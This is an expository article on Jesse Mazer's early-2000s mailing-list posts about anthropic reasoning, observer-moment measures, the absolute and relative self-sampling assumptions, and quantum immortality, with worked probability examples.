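# Jesse Mazer's mailing-list posts on anthropics and the Singularity in the early 2000s

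## The two mailing lists and the ideas their members shared

Everything and SL4 were email discussion lists that began in 1998 and 2000, respectively. Members of Everything argued about whether all possible universes exist and, if they do, how anyone can put odds on what they will see. Members of SL4 argued about the Singularity, the creation of minds more intelligent than humans and the rapid change that members expected to follow. From at least March 2001 to June 2005, Jesse Mazer wrote to Everything about anthropics, the study of what people can infer from being one particular observer at one particular time. Mazer asked how likely one experience is compared with another, and whether consciousness carries on from moment to moment.

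### Everything, SL4 and their archives

Wei Dai's *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (15 January 1998) invited readers to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai suggested some opening questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What probabilities should someone give to the different universes they might be in, before and after looking around? Why does the future seem more random than the past? The announcement also offered three papers to discuss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written on the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate humanity's future from a person's place in the order of births. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber treated universes as the output of computer programs, and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists as a universe of its own. List members called any such scheme a TOE, or "theory of everything".

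SL4 belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked future technologies by how much they unsettle people. Level four, the top of the scale, is the Singularity. A notice from the Foresight Institute, *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". Lower levels would bore them, and higher ones would look flaky.

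Some early posts to SL4 were about modest technology. In *Re: washington post article*, Greg A (2000) recommended a voicemail service with roughly the secretarial skills of a high-school intern. By April 2001, *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) was pointing readers to SL4 for its debates on building an open-source "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself, and on how the public would react to the Singularity. In *Re: Collective Volition*, posted to the list in June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) explained how a Friendly AI, one designed to be and remain benevolent, might act on what humankind would decide. Moderation kept the list to such topics. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. SL4's page for its chat room described the room as sometimes friendly to newcomers,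 unlike the list.

The best evidence that the two circles overlapped is *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message of 14 March 2010. In it, Dai (2010) noted that all three authors from the 1998 announcement now had ties to the Singularity movement. Tegmark had just joined SIAI's advisory board, Bostrom already sat on it, and Schmidhuber had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2009. While visiting SIAI for a workshop, Dai had also learned that many people there had followed Everything for years. Dai saw "a very strong correlation" between the two interests, but gave no count to support this impression. Dai was unusually well placed to form it, having belonged to both circles. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records posts to Everything from 1998 to 2010 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008.

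The overlap seems to have been lopsided, though. Dai wrote the message for members of Everything who did not yet know about the Singularity, and the replies suggest there were some. One regular, John Mikes, promised to catch up on recent thinking. A newcomer who signed as Skeletori argued that self-improving machines would still depend on trial-and-error search, so there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. Mazer already knew about the idea, having suggested to Everything in September 2001 that humanity might be on the verge of a "technological singularity" (Mazer, 2001, *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*).

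Public mirrors preserve much of both lists. Google Groups and other sites hold messages from Everything, and one mirror of SL4 dates from July 2013. The record of Mazer's posts is patchy. As early as January 2004, Bruno Marchal, another member of Everything, could not find one of them in the archive and reposted it from a private copy. Some of Mazer's words survive only in the passages that other people chose to quote in their replies. Web searches find no SL4 post by Mazer, which is weak evidence that none exists.

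### Many worlds and measure

Quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Suppose a magnet deflects an electron either up or down. Before anyone looks, the theory describes the electron as a combination of both possibilities. Textbooks usually add that the measurement makes this combination collapse, at random, into a single result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds view, which drops the collapse. In this view, the detector and the experimenter become part of the combination too. The complete description then contains an experimenter who saw "up" and another who saw "down", and the two can no longer affect each other in practice.

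Branches can have different weights, so counting them can give the wrong odds. Physicists get a branch's weight by squaring a number called its amplitude. Suppose "up" has a weight of 0.9 and "down" a weight of 0.1. Both results happen every time, but over many trials, most of the weight belongs to experimenters who have recorded "up" about nine times in ten.

*Many Worlds in Context* (Tegmark 2009) found that few of the usual objections to Everett's many-worlds interpretation are specific to quantum mechanics, and that the most controversial issues also arise in situations where quantum mechanics plays no part. For example, a machine that copies people would raise the same question as a branching world: if two people will remember being me, what should I expect to experience?

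A measure is the general version of those branch weights. It assigns each member of a collection a share of the whole, so that some things can be rarer than others even when all of them exist. Members of the Everything list badly needed one. In *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, part of a thread of 14 March 2001, Mazer (2001) pointed out that "everything" must include worlds that match ours up to some moment, after which their laws break down. The list called such lapses "white rabbits", after the one in *Alice in Wonderland*. If every universe is real, existence alone gives nobody a reason to expect ordinary events rather than white rabbits.

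Choosing a measure solves that problem, but it requires explaining why that measure is the right one. Mazer found the idea that all universes exist appealing because it removed the need for a similar explanation, of why these laws of physics hold and no others. If one mathematical structure contains 10 observers and another contains 100, an observer is ten times as likely to be in the second only if each structure counts exactly once. Mazer called this rule "one structure, one vote" and saw no reason to take it for granted.

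Michiel de Jong, another member, proposed solving this with the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs can produce. If a program's bits are chosen by coin flips, a particular 10-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. A white rabbit is an exception to a world's laws, and describing the exception takes extra bits, so worlds with white rabbits should get less weight. De Jong thought that this prior would approximate any candidate measure well enough for prediction. Mazer replied that a measure could put all the weight on a single string of bits, and its predictions would then be quite different from those of the universal prior. A day later, De Jong conceded the "big problem" and took the view that there is no global measure at all. Mazer preferred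 to look for basic assumptions that only one measure could satisfy, and this aim shaped the later posts.

### Observer-moments

Participants in the same thread did not settle whether the measure should apply to computations, to mathematical structures, or directly to observer-moments, which in Mazer's phrase would "cut out the middleman". An observer-moment is a single moment of one observer's experience, including the memories present in it. The idea comes from Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, which members of the Everything list were reading and debating.

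Bostrom began with the self-sampling assumption, which is that a person should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, which he calls the reference class. The doomsday argument applies this to birth order. Suppose you are the hundredth human ever born, and you think it equally likely that 200 or 200,000 humans will ever live. The chance of randomly picking number 100 is 1 in 200 in the first case and 1 in 200,000 in the second. Your birth rank therefore favours the short future by a thousand to one.

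In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom extended the rule from observers to observer-moments. In his example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and doesn't remember the move. Two thirds of his moments are in Room 1, so at any time he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being there. The moments can be any length, as long as they are all equally long.

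Another of Bostrom's cases shows that the choice of reference class can change the probability an observer should assign. A fair coin decides whether a machine creates one observer with a black beard (tails) or one with a black beard and one with a white beard (heads). Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, so heads produces four hour-long observer-moments and tails produces two. If all of them belong to one class, the moment of seeing a black beard makes up a quarter of the total under heads and half under tails, and someone who sees a black beard should give heads a probability of 1/3. If moments with different information belong to different classes, the probability stays at 1/2. Bostrom favoured the second treatment because it avoids doomsday-style conclusions.

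Mazer doubted that counting observers was enough. In one thought experiment, a coin flip decides whether a group of 950 people is all male and a group of 50 all female, or the reverse. A man in this situation should be 95 percent confident that the larger group is male. But if the "women" are marble statues, every conscious member of the experiment is male however the coin lands, so a man can't infer from his sex which group is larger. Mazer thought that consciousness came in degrees, and that more conscious observer-moments should carry more weight.

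### The absolute and the relative assumption

List members had two rules for reasoning with observer-moments. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you reason as if your next observer-moment were drawn from those that can follow your present one.

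Suppose Clara sits in a white room, waiting for a machine to scan her. The scan will destroy her body and build two copies, one waking in a blue room and the other in a red room. In another city, Tom is reading a newspaper. For simplicity, these four observer-moments are the only ones that exist, and each has a measure of 1/4.

The ASSA gives each of the four experiences a probability of 1/4 before Clara takes her surroundings into account. Mazer (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, admitted that asking which experience she is likely to be having may sound meaningless, since she can see the white walls. The question is still useful for comparing theories. If, under a rival theory, the machine will make 96 more copies, the white-room moment is one of 100 instead of one of four, and finding herself in it favours the first theory by 25 to 1.

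She can also ask which experience she will have next. Under the RSSA, only experiences that can follow the white room count, so blue and red each have a probability of 1/2. Tom's moment has zero or almost zero probability, although its measure equals that of either copy. Mazer called the measure "probability-of-being" and the probability of being next "probability-of-becoming".

The dispute over which rule to use developed on the Everything list itself. Marchal recalled in March 2001 that members had already discussed absolute and relative measures at length in connection with Bostrom's assumption, and he counted Russell Standish, George Levy and himself on the relative side. On the absolute side, a member quoted in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, a thread about Bostrom's thesis, was "partial to the ASSA", considered Everett its first adherent and wanted to publish a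 refutation of the RSSA. *UDASSA*, by King and Ravid, describes a later theory that combines the absolute rule with the universal prior.

Jacques Mallah, one of the sharpest critics of the relative rule, told Mazer in August 2001 that it was unnecessary. He argued that a measure M already fixes the probability of A given B as M(A and B) divided by M(B), so there could be no competing rule. Mazer replied that a survey could show how many people are over five feet tall and how many weigh over 150 pounds without showing how many of the tall ones are heavy. This reply is weak, since a complete survey would record both facts about each person. His better point was that a theory could also assign a measure to ordered pairs of observer-moments. Mallah's formula deals with two features of one moment. Since no single moment is in both the white room and the blue room, the formula gives a probability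 of zero to one following the other.

A defender of the absolute rule can still try to recover the relative one from it. Youness Ayaita, who went back through the list's older messages, saw no categorical difference between the two, because restricting the ASSA to a subclass of observer-moments gives the RSSA. This works in Clara's case. Among the moments that contain a memory of the white room, blue and red have equal measure, so each gets 1/2. But somebody has to choose the subclass, and Mallah and Mazer disagreed about what could justify the choice. Mallah thought that who counts as "you" was a matter of definition. Mazer thought that a person about to be copied, with one copy bound for heaven and the other for hell, could not escape hell by redefining "me", and that a finished theory should predict what a person will experience next.

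Mazer wanted to keep both rules. In *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM...*, Mazer (2005) applied the ASSA to the current observer-moment and the RSSA to the next one, and held that the two then stop conflicting. This view was based on Mazer's proposal from the year before that the absolute and relative probabilities determine each other.

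## How the probability of an experience and of the next one might fix each other

Mazer hoped to avoid having to choose a measure. If the absolute probability of each observer-moment depends on the conditional probabilities, and these depend on the absolute ones, perhaps only one set of numbers satisfies both requirements. Mazer explained this idea to the Everything list in early February 2004, in the thread "Request for a glossary of acronyms".

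By then the idea was almost three years old. In March 2001, Mazer had mentioned a "rough idea" that a formal version of anthropic reasoning might allow only one measure. That September, Mazer admitted to Mallah that defining each kind of probability by the other was "a bit circular", but compared it to solving simultaneous equations. For example, x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together have only one solution, x = 6 and y = 4, though neither equation determines x or y on its own.

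### Two functions

Mazer put the proposal into two statements:

- P(B|A) = F(properties of A, properties of B, P(B))
- P(B) = G(the conditional probabilities between B and every other observer-moment)

The first gives the probability that B is the next experience after A, and the second gives the absolute probability of B. A "theory of consciousness" would supply the exact forms of F and G. Mazer had no such theory and called the scheme "just my own pet theory".

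F has to include the properties of A and B because measure alone doesn't determine which experience is likely to come next. Mazer gave the example of George W. Bush sitting in the White House. Even if that moment has as much measure as any of Mazer's own, it is an unlikely next experience for Mazer because Bush's memories and personality are so different. Mazer called the missing factor "similarity". F also needs P(B), because similarity isn't enough by itself. A moment in which Mazer talks to an intelligent white rabbit could share almost all of Mazer's present memories, but its P(B) should be tiny.

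Mazer didn't know how to measure similarity, or how to combine it with P(B). Eric Hawthorne, another list member, suggested compressing the description of each moment as far as possible and seeing how much information the two descriptions share. This wouldn't settle how much a shared childhood should count compared with a shared view of a room.

Mazer modeled G on Google's ranking of web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Likewise, an observer-moment would have a high measure if many other high-measure moments had it as a likely next or past experience. Mazer took this idea partly from a thought experiment in which a machine makes two copies of a person, and one copy is later copied many times. Mazer thought this copy should have the higher measure because more future moments "reinforce" it.

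A unique solution would have removed the arbitrary choice of measure that had troubled Mazer since 2001. It would also have solved Bostrom's reference class problem, by implying that you should reason as if you were drawn from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. And Mazer would not have needed to put a measure on universes first and then add observers, which he thought treated mind and matter as separate things.

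### The equilibrium condition

On 4 February Mazer added a requirement. If you pick an observer-moment A at random using the absolute probabilities, and then pick a successor B using the conditional probabilities from A, the chance of getting any particular B should equal its absolute probability, P(B). Mazer reasoned that your current moment is also the "next" moment from the point of view of the one before it, and its probability shouldn't depend on which description you use.

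Mazer compared this to a physical system in equilibrium, whose parts keep changing while the odds of finding it in each state stay the same. In June 2005, he used the analogy of water tanks that constantly pump water into one another. Each tank is an observer-moment, the amount of water in it is its measure, and the share of its outflow that goes to another tank is a conditional probability. Each tank must take in water as fast as it pumps it out. Otherwise the levels would change, and the probability of being a given observer-moment would depend on some clock for the whole multiverse, which Mazer found implausible.

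If only three observer-moments exist, the condition becomes three equations:

- P(A) = P(A)P(A|A) + P(B)P(A|B) + P(C)P(A|C)
- P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(B)P(B|B) + P(C)P(B|C)
- P(C) = P(A)P(C|A) + P(B)P(C|B) + P(C)P(C|C)

For any number of moments, P(B) is the sum of P(B|A)P(A) over every moment A. Mazer also required the three absolute probabilities to add up to 1, and the conditional probabilities from each moment to do the same. The second requirement assumes that some next experience always follows. Mazer's message with these equations survives in a post where Hawthorne quotes another member, Saibal Mitra, quoting Mazer.

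Mazer also used the condition to argue that the ASSA and the RSSA are compatible. If you ignore what you know about your current moment and work out the odds for your next one, you get the absolute probabilities back. Standish still thought the two rules gave different answers. Suppose z is a moment that came before your present moment, y. The ASSA gives z a positive probability, while the RSSA gives it no chance of coming next. But only the RSSA's answer uses the knowledge that you are at y. Similarly, a day picked at random has a 1 in 7 chance of being a Monday, but if today is Monday, tomorrow has no chance of being one.

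### Mitra's objections

Saibal Mitra replied the same day, saying that the absolute measure completely fixes the relative one, so there was no need for a theory of consciousness. Mazer answered that three moments have nine conditional probabilities. The probabilities for what follows each moment must add up to 1, so six are free, and three equations can't determine six unknowns.

Only two of the three equations are independent. Adding all three gives P(A) + P(B) + P(C) on both sides, so any two of them imply the third. That leaves four of the six numbers free. Suppose each moment has a measure of 1/3. The equations hold if every moment repeats itself forever, and they also hold if A always leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. These would be very different lives, so the absolute probabilities alone don't determine which moment follows which.

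Mitra conceded the point but noted that the conditional probabilities do determine the absolute ones. The nine conditional probabilities form a square table, or matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the list of absolute probabilities gives the probabilities for the next moment, and the equilibrium condition requires the result to equal the original list. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Mazer used the same description in June 2005.

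For a finite number of moments, there is always at least one such list. There is only one if every moment can be reached from every other, directly or through other moments. If A and B lead only to each other and C leads only to itself, any share for C satisfies the equations, as long as A and B split the rest equally. In the 2001 message to Mallah, Mazer had already wondered whether every observer-moment might have at least a tiny chance of following every other, which would rule this case out.

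Mitra's remark simplifies the proposal. If the equilibrium condition holds and every moment can be reached from every other, G can be calculated from F as an eigenvector, so a theory of consciousness only has to specify F.

Mitra had a rival rule for the conditional probabilities. Let S be everything an observer knows at one time, including memories, and let S' be a later state that includes the memory of having been in S. The probability of going from S to S' is P(S')/P(S). The rule works well for branching worlds in which measure is divided but never lost. If Clara's white-room moment has a measure of 0.4, and the blue and red moments that follow have measures of 0.2, each has a probability of 1/2 of coming next.

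Mazer objected that the rule is inconsistent with the equilibrium equations. He made a mistake when substituting it into the first one, but his objection still holds after Mitra's correction, because each term on the right becomes P(A) and they add up to 3P(A) instead of P(A). Mitra agreed that the rule can't hold in general, and restricted it to cases where S' is compatible with only one earlier state. If several pasts lead to the same present, the observer has forgotten which one was real, and Mitra expected such amnesia to raise the probability.

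Even with that restriction, the rule fails when a machine makes copies. If the white, blue and red moments all have a measure of 1/4, as in the earlier example, blue and red each get a probability of 1, for a total of 2. If the observer might die, the total can be less than 1. Mitra accepted this second failure because he didn't believe in quantum immortality and thought conditional probability was only an approximate idea.

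Mitra's better argument was about similarity. Mazer wanted F to include it so that experience wouldn't "flit about between radically different observer-moments". Mitra asked how anyone could tell if it did, since all you know of your past is what you remember now, and those memories are part of your present observer-moment. The absolute measure can explain why life seems continuous, without a theory of succession, by giving a low probability to moments with inconsistent memories. But Clara, waiting for the scan, is asking what she will experience next, and she can't work that out from the memories she has now. If there is a fact about what comes next, Mazer still needs F.

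### Objections to absolute probability

George Levy rejected the other half of the scheme, the absolute probability distribution. He thought assuming one was like assuming an absolute frame of reference in space. In his view, people needed to assume only the observer, while the ASSA also required an objective reality.

Mazer replied that nobody had to know the absolute probabilities in advance, since the equations were supposed to yield them. Mazer accepted that the ASSA assumes an objective reality, but pointed out that objective conditional probabilities seem to do so too. A truly subjective approach would be more like Wei Dai's, in which observers can make whatever assumptions about probability they like. Mazer then asked Levy for a case in which the ASSA and the RSSA would predict different experiences even though the equilibrium condition held.

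Levy didn't give one in the next message, and argued instead that the absolute probability of any observer-moment is infinitesimal, because there are so many of them and even more states with no observer. Levy said the probabilities are meaningful only once they are normalised, or rescaled to add up to 1 over some group, which makes them conditional probabilities. Mazer could easily accept this, because the three-moment equations already normalise over observer-moments, so P(A) is the probability of being A given that you are an observer-moment at all. Levy also thought that any particular transition between conscious moments was infinitely unlikely, since most of the states a brain could decay into are unconscious. But Mazer's P(B|A) is about which experience comes next, and unconscious states are not experiences.

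Another problem is that the equilibrium equations might have no solution if there are infinitely many observer-moments. Suppose moment 1 leads only to moment 2, moment 2 only to moment 3, and so on forever. Nothing leads to moment 1, so its measure must be zero. Moment 2 gets all its measure from moment 1, so its measure is also zero. The same is true of every later moment, so the measures can't add up to 1.

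In June 2005, Stathis Papaioannou doubted that absolute measure could make any difference to the person having the experiences. If someone's measure were a trillion times higher on Monday than on Sunday or Tuesday, Monday would still last 24 hours and would not feel unusual. This argument is persuasive if measure only counts identical copies of an experience. In Mazer's scheme, though, P(B) is one of the inputs to F, so a moment with a higher measure is more likely to come next, which Mazer hoped would prevent white rabbits.

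### Does the scheme have a unique solution?

F had no formula until June 2005, when Hal Finney, another list member, asked how to calculate the conditional probabilities. Finney and others had already suggested using a form of the universal prior for the absolute probabilities. But he couldn't see how to link moments as predecessors and successors when a person's copies might be in the past, the future or another universe.

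Standish proposed calculating the probabilities by squaring quantum amplitudes, a method called the Born rule. Its advantage is that physicists have tested it. But it didn't suit Mazer's purpose, because he hoped to derive the appearance of a physical universe from the probabilities of observer-moments. Starting with the laws of that universe would assume part of what the theory was meant to explain.

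Mazer suggested multiplying similarity by measure instead. If S(A,B) is the similarity of B to A, then P(B|A) = S(A,B)P(B). Mazer substituted this into the three equations and divided each by the absolute probability on its left-hand side, which gave:

- 1 = P(A)S(A,A) + P(B)S(A,B) + P(C)S(A,C)
- 1 = P(A)S(B,A) + P(B)S(B,B) + P(C)S(B,C)
- 1 = P(A)S(C,A) + P(B)S(C,B) + P(C)S(C,C)

Three equations in three unknowns usually have one solution, and Mazer thought that the similarities might therefore determine all the probabilities.

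This derivation has two problems. First, Mazer's equations add up the water leaving each tank, but the equilibrium condition is about the water entering it. The two totals agree if A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. One reason to doubt this is that a later moment can contain a memory of an earlier one, but not the reverse. Second, dividing by P(A), P(B) and P(C) assumes that none of them is zero.

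A small example (not Mazer's) shows how much the second problem matters. Suppose each moment has a similarity of 1 to itself, A and B have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Mazer's equations then give absolute probabilities that add up to about 1.74 instead of 1. The rule can be corrected by making P(B|A) proportional to similarity times P(B), and rescaling the probabilities leaving each moment so that they add up to 1.

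One solution is P(A) = 4/15, P(B) = 4/15 and P(C) = 7/15. It gives these conditional probabilities:

| Current moment | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.465 | 0.372 | 0.163 |
| B | 0.372 | 0.465 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.814 |

Multiplying each number in the "Next is A" column by the measure of the current moment and adding the products confirms the figure for A. The sum is 4/15 × 0.465 + 4/15 × 0.372 + 7/15 × 0.093, which equals 4/15, as the equilibrium condition requires.

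But (1/2, 1/2, 0) is also a solution. C has no measure, so it never follows A or B, and so it gains none. A and B each repeat with probability 5/9 and lead to the other with probability 4/9, so their measures stay equal. Even (1, 0, 0) works, with A repeating forever. There are seven solutions, one for each way of choosing which moments have any measure, so this natural choice of F doesn't give the unique answer that Mazer hoped for. Three of the seven give all the measure to a single moment, much like the single-string measure that Mazer had raised with De Jong in 2001.

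The extra solutions come from including P(B) in F. A moment with more measure is a more likely successor, which in turn gives it more measure. Google's ranking avoids this loop because the links between pages are fixed before the ranking begins. Mazer noticed this difference and said that a closer analogy would make a link's weight depend partly on the popularity of the page it points to. With that change, the ranking problem can have many solutions instead of a single well-understood one.

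Mazer could reply that every observer-moment exists, so none should have zero measure. In this example, that leaves only the first solution, but the requirement doesn't work for every set of similarities. If a moment can't follow itself, so that its similarity to itself is 0, and the other numbers stay the same, then the only solutions have two moments alternating forever while the third has zero measure. The requirement would rule out all of them.

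The first solution also conflicts with Mazer's picture of moments reinforcing one another, because it gives C the highest measure. C resembles the other moments so little that it mostly leads back to itself and loses little measure to them. The Google analogy suggests that C should have the lowest measure, since A and B are each other's likely successors and C is an unlikely successor to both. A different F might avoid both results, but Mazer doesn't offer one in his posts.

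## Whether a person should always expect another experience

In Mazer's equations, the conditional probabilities of moving from one observer-moment to each possible next one must add up to 1, so every experience is followed by another. He took this premise from quantum immortality, the idea that a person should always expect another experience if all quantum outcomes occur.

### Ten rounds at even odds

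The usual argument for quantum immortality uses a thought experiment called quantum suicide. A device makes a measurement on a particle, with two equally likely results. The device kills the experimenter instantly after one result and does nothing after the other. The physicist Euan Squires described a version in 1986, as a game of quantum Russian roulette.

Suppose the experimenter goes through ten rounds. If each measurement has only one result, the chance of surviving them all is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. If the many-worlds view is right, the experimenter is certain to survive in some branches, which together have 1/1,024 of the original measure. In the other branches, the experimenter is dead and other people have to live with the loss.

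But the experimenter can also ask which experience will come next. A rule that counts only successors excludes the branches in which there is nobody to have an experience. In each round, it divides the measure of the surviving branch, 1/2, by the measure of all branches that contain a successor, also 1/2. The result is 1 for every round, and therefore 1 for all ten. The dispute is about whether to divide by the measure of the surviving branches or of all branches.

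### How Mazer's view changed

In September 2001, Mazer described three views of consciousness to Mallah. In the first, calling a system conscious is a matter of taste. In the second, moments of experience are real but nothing flows between them. In the third, the flow is real as well, even if it sometimes splits or merges. Mazer thought certain thought experiments made quantum immortality "very plausible" to anyone who held the third view, but that such a person could still reject it because there might be a "null observer-moment" (death) that any other moment has a small chance of becoming. That chance could grow with time.

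Mallah had argued that a measure over observer-moments gives people a finite expected age, which rules out immortality. If experience never ends, it is strange to be at an ordinary age rather than an enormous one. Mazer accepted that this was a problem and suggested several solutions. One relied on his idea that any moment might follow any other, which would let experience go on forever although each life was finite. For example, a person falling off a cliff might be more likely to wake up as somebody else, as if from a dream of falling, than to survive the fall.

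The rule that Mazer proposed in 2005, multiplying similarity by measure, shows how this could happen. Suppose the survivors of the fall have a similarity of 1 to the person falling, but only a millionth of the total measure. Unrelated moments have a similarity of just 0.00001, but half of the measure. An unrelated experience is then five times as likely to come next as surviving the fall. (The numbers are not Mazer's.)

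Another suggestion was that young observer-moments might have more measure than old ones because many futures follow from them. This could make narrow escapes less common. A person would be unlikely to face the guillotine at all, rather than surviving at the last second as it fell.

By February 2004, Mazer no longer included the null moment. He told Saibal Mitra that he was assuming the probabilities added up to 1 because "my experience will never completely end". He still allowed a small chance that the next experience would be very different from the present one.

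Five years later he treated the premise as an open question. Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, told the list that Mallah's paper against quantum immortality was disappointing. Mazer replied that such discussions often go wrong because people don't state their assumptions about the mind. He mentioned the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that experiences are distinct from brain states and that "psychophysical laws" may connect the two. Mazer suggested that such laws might also determine the probability of experiencing each branch. They could guarantee a next experience whenever a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or they could leave some chance that experience ends. Mazer didn't say which he expected.

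Mallah rejected the starting point, arguing that if experiences had no influence on what people think and say, people's reports of having them would be no evidence that they exist. He also thought his arguments from measure would hold whatever the truth about the mind.

### The case for starting from absolute measure

Mitra thought that quantum immortality came from treating conditional probability as fundamental. Someone who starts with a rule for what comes next has to give a probability of one to having some next experience, however close to death the person is. Mitra instead started with the absolute measure and treated the ratio of later to earlier measure as only an "effective" probability.

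In one round of quantum suicide, the survivor has half the measure the experimenter had before, so the effective probabilities add up to 1/2. Mitra didn't rescale them to 1. He told Mazer that conditional probability stops being well defined in such cases. In an earlier message, he had said it has no meaning for someone about to face certain death, since no later state contains a memory of that moment.

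Mitra's account of why experience seems continuous relies only on the memories within each moment. It works equally well for lives that end, because the last moment of a life can contain the same kind of memories as any other.

Mitra's approach gives the experimenter less help before the first round. The figure of 1/2 matches the ordinary chance of survival, and the missing half could be read as the chance of having no further experience. Mitra didn't read it that way and left the probability undefined in the case where the experimenter most needs it.

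In the 2009 thread, Mallah used the absolute measure as evidence against immortality. Some branches may contain 1,000-year-old people, but these people have so little measure that hardly any observer-moments belong to them. A cross-section of the population shows the same pattern, with some children, more adults and practically nobody of extreme age.

Stathis Papaioannou objected that, by this reasoning, he should expect to be four rather than thirty, since some people die in between. Mallah replied that if 10 percent of people die between those ages, the difference is too small to support any conclusion, and adulthood lasts longer than childhood anyway. Papaioannou then raised the stronger objection that if he had survived something extremely dangerous as a child, most of his observer-moments would be from before the danger, but he couldn't jump back into them. His next experience would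 depend on who he was now.

Papaioannou's point limits what Mallah's argument can prove. A person aged 999 can't infer from the rarity of 1,000-year-olds whether to expect another year. That rarity is still evidence against theories in which people grow older forever without losing measure, because nearly all observer-moments would then be extremely old.

Mallah had a second argument against such theories. Under many worlds, any arrangement of particles has some slight measure even shortly after the Big Bang, including arrangements that form a brain by chance. Most of these "Boltzmann brains" would have disordered experiences, and together they would have far more measure than the few that resembled normal people. If a person's measure could never fall, this would remain true forever, and a typical observer would not be the product of evolution. Quentin Anciaux, another member, objected that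 the argument assumes an absolute measure, which he considered meaningless. Mazer believed in an absolute measure, so he couldn't make that objection. But his equations keep only the total measure constant and allow measure to pass from one person to another, so Mallah's premise doesn't apply to them.

Standish thought critics expected too much of quantum immortality. In his view, it predicts only that each person will have a "good innings", not that people will find themselves vastly older than everyone around them. He thought the good innings might be followed by senility, rebirth as a different consciousness, some kind of afterlife, or uploading.

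### Testing the premise

Mazer could not have kept his equilibrium condition while allowing experience to end, as the following test shows. The test doesn't come from the mailing list.

Let d(A) be the chance that moment A is somebody's last. The conditional probabilities leaving A then add up to 1 − d(A). Adding together the equilibrium equations for all the moments gives:

- 1 = 1 − (the sum of P(A)d(A) over every moment A)

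The left side is the total measure, and the right side is the part of it that passes to a successor. If a moment with a measure of 1/3 has a 3 percent chance of being the last, the right side is 0.99 and the equations have no solution. The equations can have a solution only if every moment with positive measure is certain to have a successor.

Births cause the opposite problem. Standish told Mazer in June 2005 that a birth moment has no predecessor by definition. No measure flows into it, so it and the rest of that life have zero measure, like the infinite chain that starts at moment 1.

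The null moment from 2001 doesn't solve this. If death leads only to itself, measure can flow into it but not out. The measure of each moment can then stay constant only if none flows into death, so every moment that could eventually lead to death must have a measure of zero. If everybody is mortal, that includes every experience, which leaves all the measure in death.

Mazer's cliff example works better. If dying people's last moments lead to newborns' first moments, births restore the measure that deaths remove. But this is a strange kind of immortality, since the newborn remembers nothing of the earlier life. Some forgetting is unavoidable if there are only finitely many observer-moments, because an endless series of experiences must eventually repeat one. A moment includes its memories, so when it repeats, the person will have forgotten everything that happened in between.

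Another way to repair the equations allows people to die for good. It adds a term s(B) for measure that enters at B without coming from an earlier moment:

- P(B) = s(B) + (the sum of P(B|A)P(A) over every moment A)

Suppose a life consists of three moments, in childhood, adulthood and old age. A child has a 0.9 chance of reaching adulthood, an adult has a 0.5 chance of reaching old age, and old age is the last moment. If new measure enters only at childhood, the three measures are about 0.426, 0.383 and 0.191. Births add 0.426 and deaths remove the same amount, so the measures stay constant even though nobody lives forever.

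The disadvantage is that someone has to choose s, which sets how new measure is divided among possible births. Standish was willing to use an absolute measure for birth moments and the relative rule for all later moments. Mazer wanted the equations to determine the measure without that choice.

Mazer's original system therefore assumes endless experience, so finding a version of it with exactly one solution would not be evidence that anyone's experience goes on forever.

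### Immortalists and mortalists

Supporters of many worlds still disagree about quantum immortality. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) divides them into "immortalists", such as Tegmark in a 1998 paper, and "mortalists", such as the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. Tegmark has since changed his mind and now expects only the ordinary chance of survival. O'Brien argues that the mortalists' position is tenable but requires assumptions that many of them would rather avoid.

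The argument covers only ideal cases, in which death comes at the moment of branching. If there is a delay, the experimenter may already be on a doomed branch without knowing it, and has no reason to feel certain of surviving. Most deaths, including the fall from a cliff in Mazer's example, are not ideal cases. In a passage that Mallah quoted to the list, Tegmark expected his brain cells to "gradually give out" and his self-awareness to fade until the end was an anticlimax.

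Papineau's objection to expecting survival applies directly to Mazer's premise. After a round of quantum suicide, survivors can be certain that they survived. Papineau thinks it is a mistake to assume this certainty before the round, when the surviving branch accounts for only half of what will happen. He calls the mistake "premature renormalisation". O'Brien replies that this treats the weights of branches as objective chances, although under many worlds every outcome is certain to occur. The dispute is over how to turn weights into expectations.

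O'Brien separates the question "What should I expect to happen?" from the question "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" The usual quantum probabilities apply to the first. For the second, only futures that contain a successor to me are relevant. Similarly, people who wonder what home they could give a child don't consider the futures in which they remain childless. Mazer's scheme starts from the second kind of question. So does *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), which treats what an observer should expect to experience next as the central question of physics, ahead of what the world is like.

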